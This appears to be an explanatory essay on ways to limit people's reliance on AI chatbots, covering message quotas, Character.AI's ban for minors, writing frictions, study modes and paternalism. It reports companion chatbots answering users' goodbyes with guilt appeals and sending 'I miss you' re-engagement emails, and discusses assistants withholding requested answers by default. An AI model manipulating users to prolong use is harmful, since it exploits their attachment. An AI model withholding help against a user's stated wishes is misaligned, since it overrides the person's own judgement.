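A daily message limit can also be a way to sell subscriptions. Seewa AI, a companion site, allows ten free messages a day and sells subscriptions for $12.49 or $24.99 a month. "The game is to restrict as much free usage as possible," Noé Campo, who built the site, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism.

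A quota that people can pay to remove is a poor way to reduce overuse, because the heaviest users have the most reason to pay. It may also cut people off halfway through something useful. AI companies could learn from their own records how many people pay when they reach a quota and how many stop for the day, though not how many open a rival chatbot.

### Interrupted conversations

Some chatbots for people with cognitive impairment, such as dementia, end or interrupt long conversations. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied how 45 people aged 60 or over experienced these and other restrictions. They interviewed 31 people with mild or moderate impairment and relied on doctors and family members for the other 14. Most of the systems dealt with health questions or memory training, but 12 people used chatbots for companionship.

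Participants said that some systems limited how long they could talk without a break, and that others interrupted them to suggest doing something else or contacting their family. One man's doctor knew that he enjoyed chatting with AI and recommended a chatbot designed for people with his condition. He joked that there was no risk of addiction because "the robot will actually push me away".

A 66-year-old woman with mild impairment complained that limits on her chatting time, extra steps and having to involve other people had made it harder to do things she could do alone. Caregivers tended to approve of the interruptions. One doctor worried that AI would weaken patients' already fragile relationships.

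Almost everyone with mild impairment objected to some of the restrictions, though not necessarily to the time limits. People with severe impairment seemed to have few complaints, but Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that the restrictions suited this group. People with severe impairment used the systems less, caregivers often pressed the buttons for them, and some may have been unable to express dissatisfaction. A company that asked only caregivers could easily conclude that its limits worked well.

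The interviews show that a limit can feel demeaning to someone who can still judge when to stop. That is also a risk with ordinary chatbots, whose users are mostly healthy adults. The interviews don't show whether the interruptions reduced use or led to more contact with other people.

### Character.AI's ban for minors

Character.AI used a time cap only as a step towards a ban. On 29 October 2025, after lawsuits accused it of endangering children, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Until then, it limited them to two hours a day, and *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes to Protect Younger and Vulnerable Users* reports that this limit was to shrink gradually to zero. The site gets about 184 million visits a month from users of all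 ages, according to Jones in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*.

Some young users felt they had lost something they needed. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) quotes one who had used a companion app to manage their mental health and could no longer do so "because I am still a minor". Others accepted that younger users needed protection but wanted sensible limits and a block on sexual material, without losing emotional and creative support.

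In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of distress after 30 events in which companies changed or withdrew AI companions. The events took place on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. For each event, they measured how often posts on related Reddit forums expressed feelings such as anxiety or loneliness. They used the trend before the event and posts from comparison forums to estimate what would have happened without it.

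Across the events, expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately. Several kinds of distress rose more when a change removed or severely restricted the features people used to maintain the relationship. Advance warning may help, since Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when they knew an immersive AI conversation was about to end.

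These results probably exaggerate how upsetting a typical change is. The researchers included changes short of a complete loss of access only if there was already evidence that users had reacted badly. The analysis also measures what people wrote rather than how they were doing, and the change may have led upset users to post more. Still, the possibility of more suicidal thoughts is serious enough that a company should offer other support before it cuts off people who are attached to a chatbot.

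### Where the young users went

Many teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit after the ban, and small companies competed to attract them. Dennis Colley, who launched a companion site called HereHaven in January 2026, told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that people were leaving Character.AI and that he was "totally trying to capitalise on it". He described his core users as "16 to 25, give or take". Campo promoted Seewa on more than 40 Reddit pages.

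Some of these sites were riskier than the one the teenagers had left. Seewa claimed that conversations were encrypted, but Campo could read them. OpenCharacter let users connect AI models without safety restrictions. Many of the platforms the Bureau reviewed only required users to tick a box to prove their age.

Other teenagers may never have left Character.AI. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) describes anecdotal evidence that young people still access the platform, where it is easy to sign up with a false age.

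The Bureau's report doesn't show how many teenagers moved to another site and how many stopped. Seewa had nearly 400 users, a tiny fraction of Character.AI's total, when Campo spoke to the Bureau. Most of the banned teenagers may have stopped or used something safer. The ban could have reduced the total time teenagers spent with AI characters while putting a minority of them in more danger.

### National restrictions

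China's experience suggests that many users will still find an alternative under a national rule, although such a rule should leave them fewer. Before the country's new measures took effect in July 2026, several large companies restricted or withdrew characters that users had created, while other companion services made smaller changes and kept operating. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts about this from the social network RedNote, along with about 3,400 comments and replies. Some users moved to another service. Others tried to rebuild their companion, sometimes on their own computer, which took equipment and skills that not everyone had.

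Some users who moved had saved their old conversations but found that the new version of their companion didn't share their memories or talk in the familiar way. The researchers chose posts to understand people's experiences, so they can't say how common any response was. They also don't claim that the measures caused any particular company to withdraw its characters.

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, partly because the service had no age checks, and OpenAI blocked access from Italy for about four weeks. In a 2023 paper, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. They reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. Use of tools that get around internet blocks also increased.

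In 2024, the two economists found a more mixed pattern in data on over 36,000 programmers. For a short time after the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code, while experienced ones did less on routine tasks. The sharp fall in the first paper may therefore not be a reliable guide. The recovery is also hard to interpret, because some people had probably gone back to working without ChatGPT while others had got around the block. Four weeks was also too short to show whether anyone had learned to rely on ChatGPT less.

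### The "Brainrot" proposal

Chalkidis and Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, argue that AI developers and researchers have neglected the risks that people will lose skills by relying on AI and become addicted to it. They ran a keyword search on the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. Only ten dealt with threats to people's thinking or mental health, and only two with addiction, though the search may have missed some papers.

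To reduce dependence, the two researchers propose soft and hard forms of what they call disengagement. In the soft form, the assistant suggests that the user stop. Developers could train it to recognise problematic use from conversations, or have it suggest stopping after a set time. In the hard form, the assistant stops responding once the user reaches a quota. The quota could depend on time or on the content of the conversation, and they want it to protect the most vulnerable people, such as teenagers who use AI heavily.

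The researchers expect people who are addicted to ignore soft limits, much as smokers and gamblers ignore warnings, so they think hard limits are "most likely necessary". Companies can already enforce hard limits, since their cost-based quotas work the same way. The researchers also suggest a quota could help people whose jobs push them to overwork, by letting them stop without having to justify it.

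The researchers are right that people dismiss most soft limits, but they haven't tested soft or hard limits on users. Hard limits also have drawbacks. In the GoalKeeper study, people set looser limits when they expected the phone to lock until midnight. A heavy user who is attached to a chatbot may be in distress when the quota runs out. A time limit would also miss people who delegate a lot in short sessions.

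A quota based on content could in principle limit delegation, but the assistant would have to guess which skills each user wants to keep. Chalkidis and Søgaard don't explain how it would do this. Their proposal would be easier to defend if users chose the quota, or if parents chose it for younger children.

### When another chatbot will do

People can get around a hard limit in one chatbot by opening another, but how well this works depends on what they want. A student who needs an essay can switch to any of several assistants with little loss, but someone who has talked to the same character every night for a year may find that no other chatbot can replace it, as some of the RedNote users did.

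Limits in a single product therefore have the least effect on delegation. They probably affect emotional attachment more, but they also cause attached users more distress. The teenagers who moved from Character.AI to smaller sites show that even they may accept a substitute.

A limit on the user's device could cover several chatbots at once, as MyTime's daily limit did with distracting apps. But people also use AI on work computers and inside other software, such as search engines, and blocking all of these would prevent a lot of useful work. Laws can cover every company that operates in a country, though the small sites in the Bureau's report suggest that regulators have trouble keeping up.

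### What providers gain from return visits

Chalkidis and Søgaard think companies that sell AI assistants have no clear incentive to encourage people to leave, because this reduces traffic and possibly income. OpenAI disagrees. When it introduced the break reminder, it wrote, "Our goals are aligned with yours," arguing that people who find ChatGPT helpful will want it to do more and decide to subscribe.

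OpenAI's argument about long sessions is reasonable. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee pays no more for a third hour than for the first, and each answer costs the company money to produce, so a break reminder might even save it a little. But a subscriber who stops opening ChatGPT every day may soon cancel. A company in this position risks less revenue by interrupting long sessions than by discouraging return visits.

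The reminders in ChatGPT and Claude fit this reasoning. They count time rather than how often someone comes back, even though frequency of return was the better sign of dependence in Milton and colleagues' survey. But the companies may have chosen time because people already know timers from their phones, so the choice isn't proof that they put profit first.

The conflict is much clearer in companion apps. According to the Bureau, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School analysed 1,200 goodbyes on six of the most downloaded apps. In 37.4% of cases, the chatbot replied with emotional manipulation, such as an appeal to guilt. A follow-up study found that these replies could increase activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. These users had already decided to stop, which is what a break reminder is meant to achieve.

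Some companies also contact people who have left. Campo set up automatic emails to users who had been silent for several days, with messages such as "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?" *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes emails from new characters on Character.AI that encourage people to chat with more of them. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found game-like elements and many manipulative design features in five popular companion apps.

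Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that recent general-purpose assistants also try to prolong conversations, though in a milder way. They have noticed that these assistants tend to end a long answer with an offer to do more, but they call this observation anecdotal. If they are right, a user could receive a break reminder just after an invitation to continue.

Lawmakers could restrict these techniques directly, as California's early draft tried to do and as China's ban on inducing dependence may do. A rule against making people feel guilty for saying goodbye would not need a timer or an age check, and it would not restrict people who want to keep talking. But it would help only people who are already trying to leave, and it would not address delegation.

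## Friction and redirection inside the conversation

An assistant can limit delegation by asking about a request before acting on it. If a student types "write the introduction to my essay", a timer adds only a few seconds to the day's total, but the assistant could ask whether the student needs a finished paragraph or wants to get better at writing one. Depending on the reply, it could write the paragraph, comment on the student's own attempt or suggest a first step.

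Redirection means steering a user towards their own effort, another activity or another person. It is more flexible than a block, which also makes it easier to get round. A locked phone stays locked whatever its user says, but an assistant responds to what users say and usually can't check whether it is true or why they are asking. A student can say that they have already tried the problem, or that they are a teacher preparing an answer sheet. They can also ask for "an example of a good introduction" on the same topic, or start a new chat.

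Some designs try to stop users from talking the assistant into giving the answer. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an assistant that ignores direct requests for the final answer and nudges the user towards the next step. Hints and the solution are behind buttons that unlock only after the user has attempted the current step. A user in a hurry could probably still type anything as an attempt and then click.

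Existing products can ask users what they want but rarely do. *TeachLM* (2025) informally tested the learning modes of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by hand and found that all three spent almost no time finding out what the student already knew, what they wanted to learn or why. The products may have changed since.

### Six kinds of friction

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, compared six kinds of friction with an ordinary chatbot. They wanted to keep people involved in their work, not to make them use AI less. Each of the 24 participants wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on general topics such as nuclear power. They wrote one with the ordinary chatbot, one without AI and one with each kind of friction, in varying order. After each paragraph, they rated the workload and how much the writing felt like their own.

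| Condition | How it worked | Average sense of ownership (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Answered normally | 2.00 |
| Four keys | Showed the answer only while the user held down four keys with both hands | 3.00 |
| Own answer first | Replied only after the user had drafted an answer | 3.04 |
| Timed lockout | Showed the answer for 15 seconds at a time and prevented copying | 3.21 |
| One sentence | Gave one sentence per reply | 3.38 |
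| Length rule | Required a prompt of at least 20 words and replied with about half as many | 3.92 |
| Questions only | Replied only with Socratic questions, which challenge the user's reasoning | 4.25 |
| No AI | The participant wrote alone | 4.71 |

All six frictions increased workload, time and the sense of ownership. A paragraph took about three minutes with the ordinary chatbot, but about six with questions only and six and a half under the length rule.

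Later in the same session, after an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, participants wrote down as much of their paragraphs as they could remember. On a scale from 0 to 1, they averaged 0.38 for the paragraph they had written with the ordinary chatbot. Socratic questioning raised this to 0.78. The other frictions also improved recall, except for the one that asked for the user's own answer first.

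That exception is useful to designers considering the seemingly obvious remedy of asking people to think before they see an answer. Participants contributed ideas, but the chatbot then turned those ideas into finished prose that participants could copy. Chen and Gero suggest that an initial contribution may not be enough if the AI still does the rest.

The participants also tried to identify which of four sentences they had written. By the published averages, 15 of the 24 succeeded with the ordinary chatbot, 23 with the questions and all 24 with the single sentences. These two frictions left people to write most of the text themselves, and people tend to remember their own words better than words they are given. The memory tests therefore mainly confirm that people had done more of the writing, and don't show that anyone became a better writer.

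Writing without AI gave the highest average recall, at 0.88, and the strongest sense of ownership. It was also faster, on average, than writing with AI under any of the frictions. For a short opinion paragraph, someone who wanted to do their own thinking would have done better without the chatbot. Friction may help more when people need information or feedback they can't supply themselves, but these tasks required no research.

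The length rule and the timed lockout frustrated people the most, and about equally. One participant complained of having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words". Another, whose answer disappeared before they finished reading, called revealing it again a waste of time. Under the lockout, some asked for shorter answers they could read before the text vanished, and one gave up on the chatbot and wrote the paragraph alone. A lockout may thus reduce reliance on AI, but it can also distract people from their argument by making them think about how to get the text back.

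Some participants got around the length rule. One padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text into new prompts. The researchers had tried to block padding with repeated text. People can satisfy a rule based on word count, like one based on minutes, without doing what it is meant to encourage.

Whether a friction helped also depended on what the person needed. One participant already knew what to argue and wanted facts to support it, so the Socratic questions were an obstacle. When asked to design their own chatbot, many participants described one that could switch between questions and direct help, or one with frictions they could turn on and off.

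Each person used each friction for only one paragraph, in a session of about an hour. So the experiment can't show whether the frictions would keep working, how soon people would switch them off, or whether anyone would write differently afterwards.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

A stronger test is to give people an AI, then take it away and see how well they do without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. During maths practice, some students had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints but not the solution. A third group had no AI.

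Students who practiced with GPT Base earned practice grades 48% higher than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor earned grades 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, but students' work without the AI did not improve nearly as much as their practice grades had. A company that judged GPT Tutor by practice grades would therefore greatly overestimate how much it helped students learn.

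According to PsyPost, most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, and the program got it right only 51% of the time. Students copied the mistakes. Some of the harm might have come from these wrong answers, and GPT Tutor also had the teachers' hints. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of withholding the answer.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) later tested 1,222 people on fractions and reading comprehension in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the fraction experiments, some participants had a chatbot that already held the correct solutions, so wrong answers were not a problem. They could type "answer?" to get a solution. The chatbot was then removed without warning, and they had three more problems to solve.

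In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped 20%, compared with 11%. However, the researchers had excluded people who solved too few practice problems, and weaker participants could avoid exclusion by using the AI. The second experiment addressed this problem by testing everyone beforehand. Among the 585 people in the analysis, the gap in problems solved was smaller (71% compared with 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

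How people used the AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for direct answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, although their scores before the experiment were similar. Participants also earned the same however many problems they solved, and some who skipped problems may just have found fractions tedious after 11 easy ones. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have been less persistent the next day.

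An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 American undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay. Only some of them were allowed to use AI. On a test taken right afterwards without AI, the students allowed to use it for the essay scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

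Most of the students who used AI treated it as a tutor. About 9% used it only to do the work for them, and their essays got much higher marks than the control group's in the first session. When everyone wrote another essay a week later without AI, that advantage had disappeared. But this group had only an estimated seven students.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The undergraduates earned more for doing well and had little to gain by finishing the study session early, whereas a student doing homework can stop once a chatbot has given them the answers. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which those who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the fall in exam scores linked to AI.

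The harm therefore seems to come from handing over the work rather than from having access to an assistant. Friction on every request would inconvenience the many people who already ask for explanations, so it makes more sense to steer only those who hand over the work. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that tried to do this, each comparing people who used the same AI tool with and without some form of steering.

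| How researchers steered learners | Effect on later test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Hints in place of answers (GPT Tutor) | +0.18 |
| A structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Written guidance | +0.22 |
| Required note-taking | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| A tutor that guided students step by step | No clear difference |
| Written guidance, in another experiment | No increase, though students pasted in fewer questions |

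Four successes out of six is encouraging, and some of the methods were very simple. But these are scores on tests taken without the AI, which don't show whether people kept asking for hints when nobody was steering them. Researchers have rarely removed the friction, left the AI available and watched what people did.

The tests also need supervision. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compared maths problems that AI can easily answer with ones it can't. After ChatGPT's release, students' retention of the first kind fell in supervised tests, but their odds of answering them correctly in unsupervised tests rose by 85%, probably because they used AI during the test.

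### Study modes

The best-known friction of this kind is study mode, which OpenAI launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes it as step-by-step guidance "instead of quick answers". In this mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions, gives hints and checks what the student has understood. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that if a student asks for the answer outright, ChatGPT replies that working it out is a better way to learn.

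Users can also switch off ChatGPT's study mode in the middle of a conversation. On a computer, they place the cursor next to the word "Study" and press Backspace (OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*), which takes about as much effort as tapping "Ignore Limit" on an iPhone. Some students may get answers without switching it off. *TeachLM* found in a hands-on test that the mode still gave away answers with minimal prompting, and OpenAI acknowledges that it sometimes answers directly.

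Parents and schools can make the mode harder to avoid. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can set "Study hours", during which new conversations start in study mode. Some universities and schools can require the mode in the accounts they manage. Neither arrangement covers Projects or GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT). Study hours also don't apply to conversations that are already open, so a teenager could avoid study mode by continuing a chat started earlier.

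OpenAI tested study mode in a randomised experiment with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports that students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a group without AI. In neuroscience, where some students had technical problems, the scores showed no clear difference.

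The experiment is good evidence that study mode can be useful, but it doesn't show that withholding answers helped. The comparison group studied with Google Search and YouTube, and no group had ordinary ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes' result suggests that an ordinary chatbot would have had some benefit too. The students also had little reason to turn study mode off, since they were revising for an exam and had no homework to hand in. OpenAI itself asks whether the gains and the accompanying study behaviour will last, and Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* (2026) notes the lack of published long-term results.

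A trial at five British secondary schools comes closer to ordinary schoolwork. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the education company Eedi tested LearnLM, an AI model trained for teaching, in maths lessons with 165 students. Students who had its help solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. The tutors praised the model's Socratic questions. So questions need not discourage students, at least in a lesson where they can't press a key to get the answer.

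Outside the classroom, the students who most need a study mode are probably the least likely to leave it on. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) cites surveys of science and engineering students in which 54% used AI to support their own reasoning and 46% used it as a shortcut to answers. The first group may like study mode but gain little from its restrictions. The shortcut users would have to choose it again each time they had homework, and most of HabitLab's long-term users stopped choosing obstacles when they faced a similar repeated choice. Chen and Gero suggest studying when people turn such frictions on and off over days or weeks. OpenAI could study this with its own records, but none of its posts on study mode reports how many students switch it off.

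### Support that fades

A good tutor adjusts their help as the student improves. Liu and colleagues describe a mentor who solves the first few coding problems a student brings, then realises that the student is only learning to ask, and starts to hold back. An ordinary assistant would keep solving the problems in the same way.

Teachers call this kind of temporary support scaffolding. An assistant that scaffolded a skill might begin with a worked example, later offer only a hint, and finally wait for the student to ask for help. It would need to record what the student had managed alone and bring back help when a harder problem came up. The student might give up or open another chatbot if the assistant held back too early, but might learn to solve problems only with hints if it never held back.

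There is hardly any evidence on whether assistants can do this. According to *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses*, no earlier study had examined whether a tutor that withholds answers adapts its help even while a student is stuck on a single problem. Gradually reducing help over months is harder still. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, on AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students, found that an assistant barred from answering for students could help them regulate their learning. It calls for longer follow-up to see whether such benefits last.

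Better evidence may come from Estonia, where OpenAI and its university partners are studying nearly 20,000 students aged 16 to 18 over several months. They plan to track persistence as well as results. To learn about fading, they would also need to reduce the support for some students and compare them with the rest.

### A student who wants to write her own first drafts

In a British survey reported by The Decoder, 12% of students said in 2026 that they put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. Suppose one of them studies history and has an essay due every Friday. For a term, she has edited first drafts written by a chatbot. She wants to write the drafts herself again, but still have the chatbot check dates and criticise her arguments.

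A 30-minute daily cap or a break reminder would come too late to keep her from getting a draft, because the chatbot writes one in under a minute. The cap is more likely to stop her on a good evening, when she has written the draft herself and is arguing with the chatbot about the second paragraph.

Her third option is to write a rule on a Sunday, when nothing is due: "If I start an essay, I draft the outline first." This is an if-then plan for something to do instead of something to avoid. She saves the rule in the assistant's settings. When she next asks for help with an essay, the assistant shows her the rule and asks for her outline.

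Her rule addresses the right behaviour, but it can fail. The assistant may not recognise the essay if she pastes in her notes and asks it to "turn these into 1,500 words". She may also satisfy the rule by typing three vague headings, then have the assistant write the full draft. Similarly, Chen and Gero's participants had to answer first, but the AI then wrote up their ideas. The assistant should therefore respond to the outline with questions or comments, and her rule should go further, perhaps to "I write the first full draft before I ask for any text".

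The hardest moment comes at eleven on a Thursday night, when she writes, "Forget the rule, I just need a draft." If the assistant always gives in at once, the rule is a soft limit and she will probably get used to overriding it. If it refuses, she can go elsewhere. The assistant could instead remind her once, offer to help with the first paragraph, and then do as she asks. She could also decide on the Sunday that any change to the rule takes effect the day after she asks for it. Changes were also delayed under the time limits that lasted 12 weeks in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, but nobody seems to have tried this with a rule like hers.

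If she keeps to the rule, the assistant should prompt her less, so that starting an essay becomes her cue instead of the assistant's question. It might ask every time at first, later only when she requests text without having shared an outline, and finally skip some weeks at random until she clearly no longer needs the prompts.

That could take much longer than she expects. In Lally and colleagues' study, the median volunteer took 66 days to form a habit they were meant to repeat daily. At one essay a week, 66 repetitions would take well over a year. Nobody knows whether the number of repetitions matters in quite this way, but an assistant that stopped prompting her after three good essays would almost certainly be stopping too early. She could form the habit faster by applying the rule to shorter pieces too, such as seminar notes and long emails.

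| Approach | Likely failure | What researchers have tested | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | It leaves the quick request for a draft untouched | People locked out of one app often open another | She would switch chatbots in the same way |
| Break reminder | It comes after the draft, and she dismisses it | Phone users dismiss most time warnings | ChatGPT's reminder works no better |
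| Her own rule, with prompts | She gives a token outline, overrides the rule or switches chatbot | If-then plans help with many goals, and hints protect learning better than answers do | The assistant recognises essays, and she keeps the rule under pressure |
| The same rule, with fewer and fewer prompts | The prompts stop too early, or she never learns to act without them | Repeating an action after the same cue can make it automatic | Fading prompts from an assistant leaves a lasting habit |

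The rule is the most promising of these because it is the only one that applies to the drafting, but it also depends on the most untested steps. The student can check whether it works by writing a whole essay without AI once a month. If the essays improve or become less frightening to start, the rule is doing some good, even if she still needs the prompts.

### What developers tell their assistants

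Some of the guidance AI companies write for their models bears on reliance. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that helpfulness should reflect care for people's deeper interests and intentions, rather than simply following instructions or pleasing the user, while treating people as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them".

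The constitution accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, so Claude should just write it. The case is different if the person has said they want to improve their skills. Claude should also avoid encouraging people to use or rely on it more than is in their real interest. It can support someone who depends on it emotionally while showing that it cares about them having other people to turn to.

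OpenAI says its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its own models, commits it to optimising responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording allows long sessions that benefit the user, but it doesn't specify who decides whether a session was beneficial, or how.

Under either document, the history student should get some help with her rule because she asked for it. Neither gives a company much reason to quiz every user who wants a draft. But both documents describe intended behaviour, and Askell and Carlsmith concede that Claude might not always live up to the constitution's ideals. To find out how often it does, someone would have to test whether the assistant still respects a user's stated goal weeks later, and after the user has begged it to ignore that goal.

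### The charge of paternalism

An adult who asks for a cover letter and gets a question about their learning goals has good reason to be annoyed. They may have a disability that makes writing slow, or be writing in their third language. The assistant knows almost nothing about them, and a company would be presumptuous to decide from a single request that they ought to practise writing.

One reply is that starting with a hint is no more paternalistic than starting with the answer, because the company has already made a choice for its users. Liu and colleagues describe current assistants as short-sighted collaborators that offer instant, complete answers and almost never hold back. People who prefer a patient tutor have to ask for one every time.

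The reply is only partly convincing. Someone who asks for an answer and gets a hint hasn't received what they asked for. Defaulting to hints would be as respectful as defaulting to answers only if people's requests were no evidence of what they want. Still, the reply does support making the choice easy. An assistant could ask new users once which skills they want to keep, and let them say "none".

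Who wrote the rule matters a great deal. When the assistant asks the history student for an outline, it is following an instruction she gave it on Sunday. If it asked every student for an outline because a company thought outlines were good for them, the rule would come from outside, and she might resent it or work around it. A university that requires adults to use study mode therefore needs to justify the requirement by what the course is meant to teach.

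Users also need to be able to see the friction. An assistant that secretly gave vaguer answers to make people think harder would be deceiving them, even if they learned more. People would also find it hard to complain about the friction, because they would mistake it for a bad answer. Chen and Gero recommend that future frictions be easier to understand and adjust. The assistant could say that it is holding back the draft because of the user's rule, and tell them how to get it.

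A fixed policy of redirection can fail people in another way. Askell and Carlsmith give the example of training Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest. They worry that Claude would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A policy of always telling lonely users to call a friend could go wrong in the same way, since a user whose friend has just died may want to talk about that death.

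The hardest case remains the student's message on Thursday night, because she made both the rule and the request to drop it. An outsider can't tell which expresses what she really wants. She may be giving in to a temptation she foresaw, or she may have spent the week looking after a sick parent. The assistant can remind her of the rule she wrote and ask whether anything has changed. Unless she agreed in advance to a delay, it should then write the draft.
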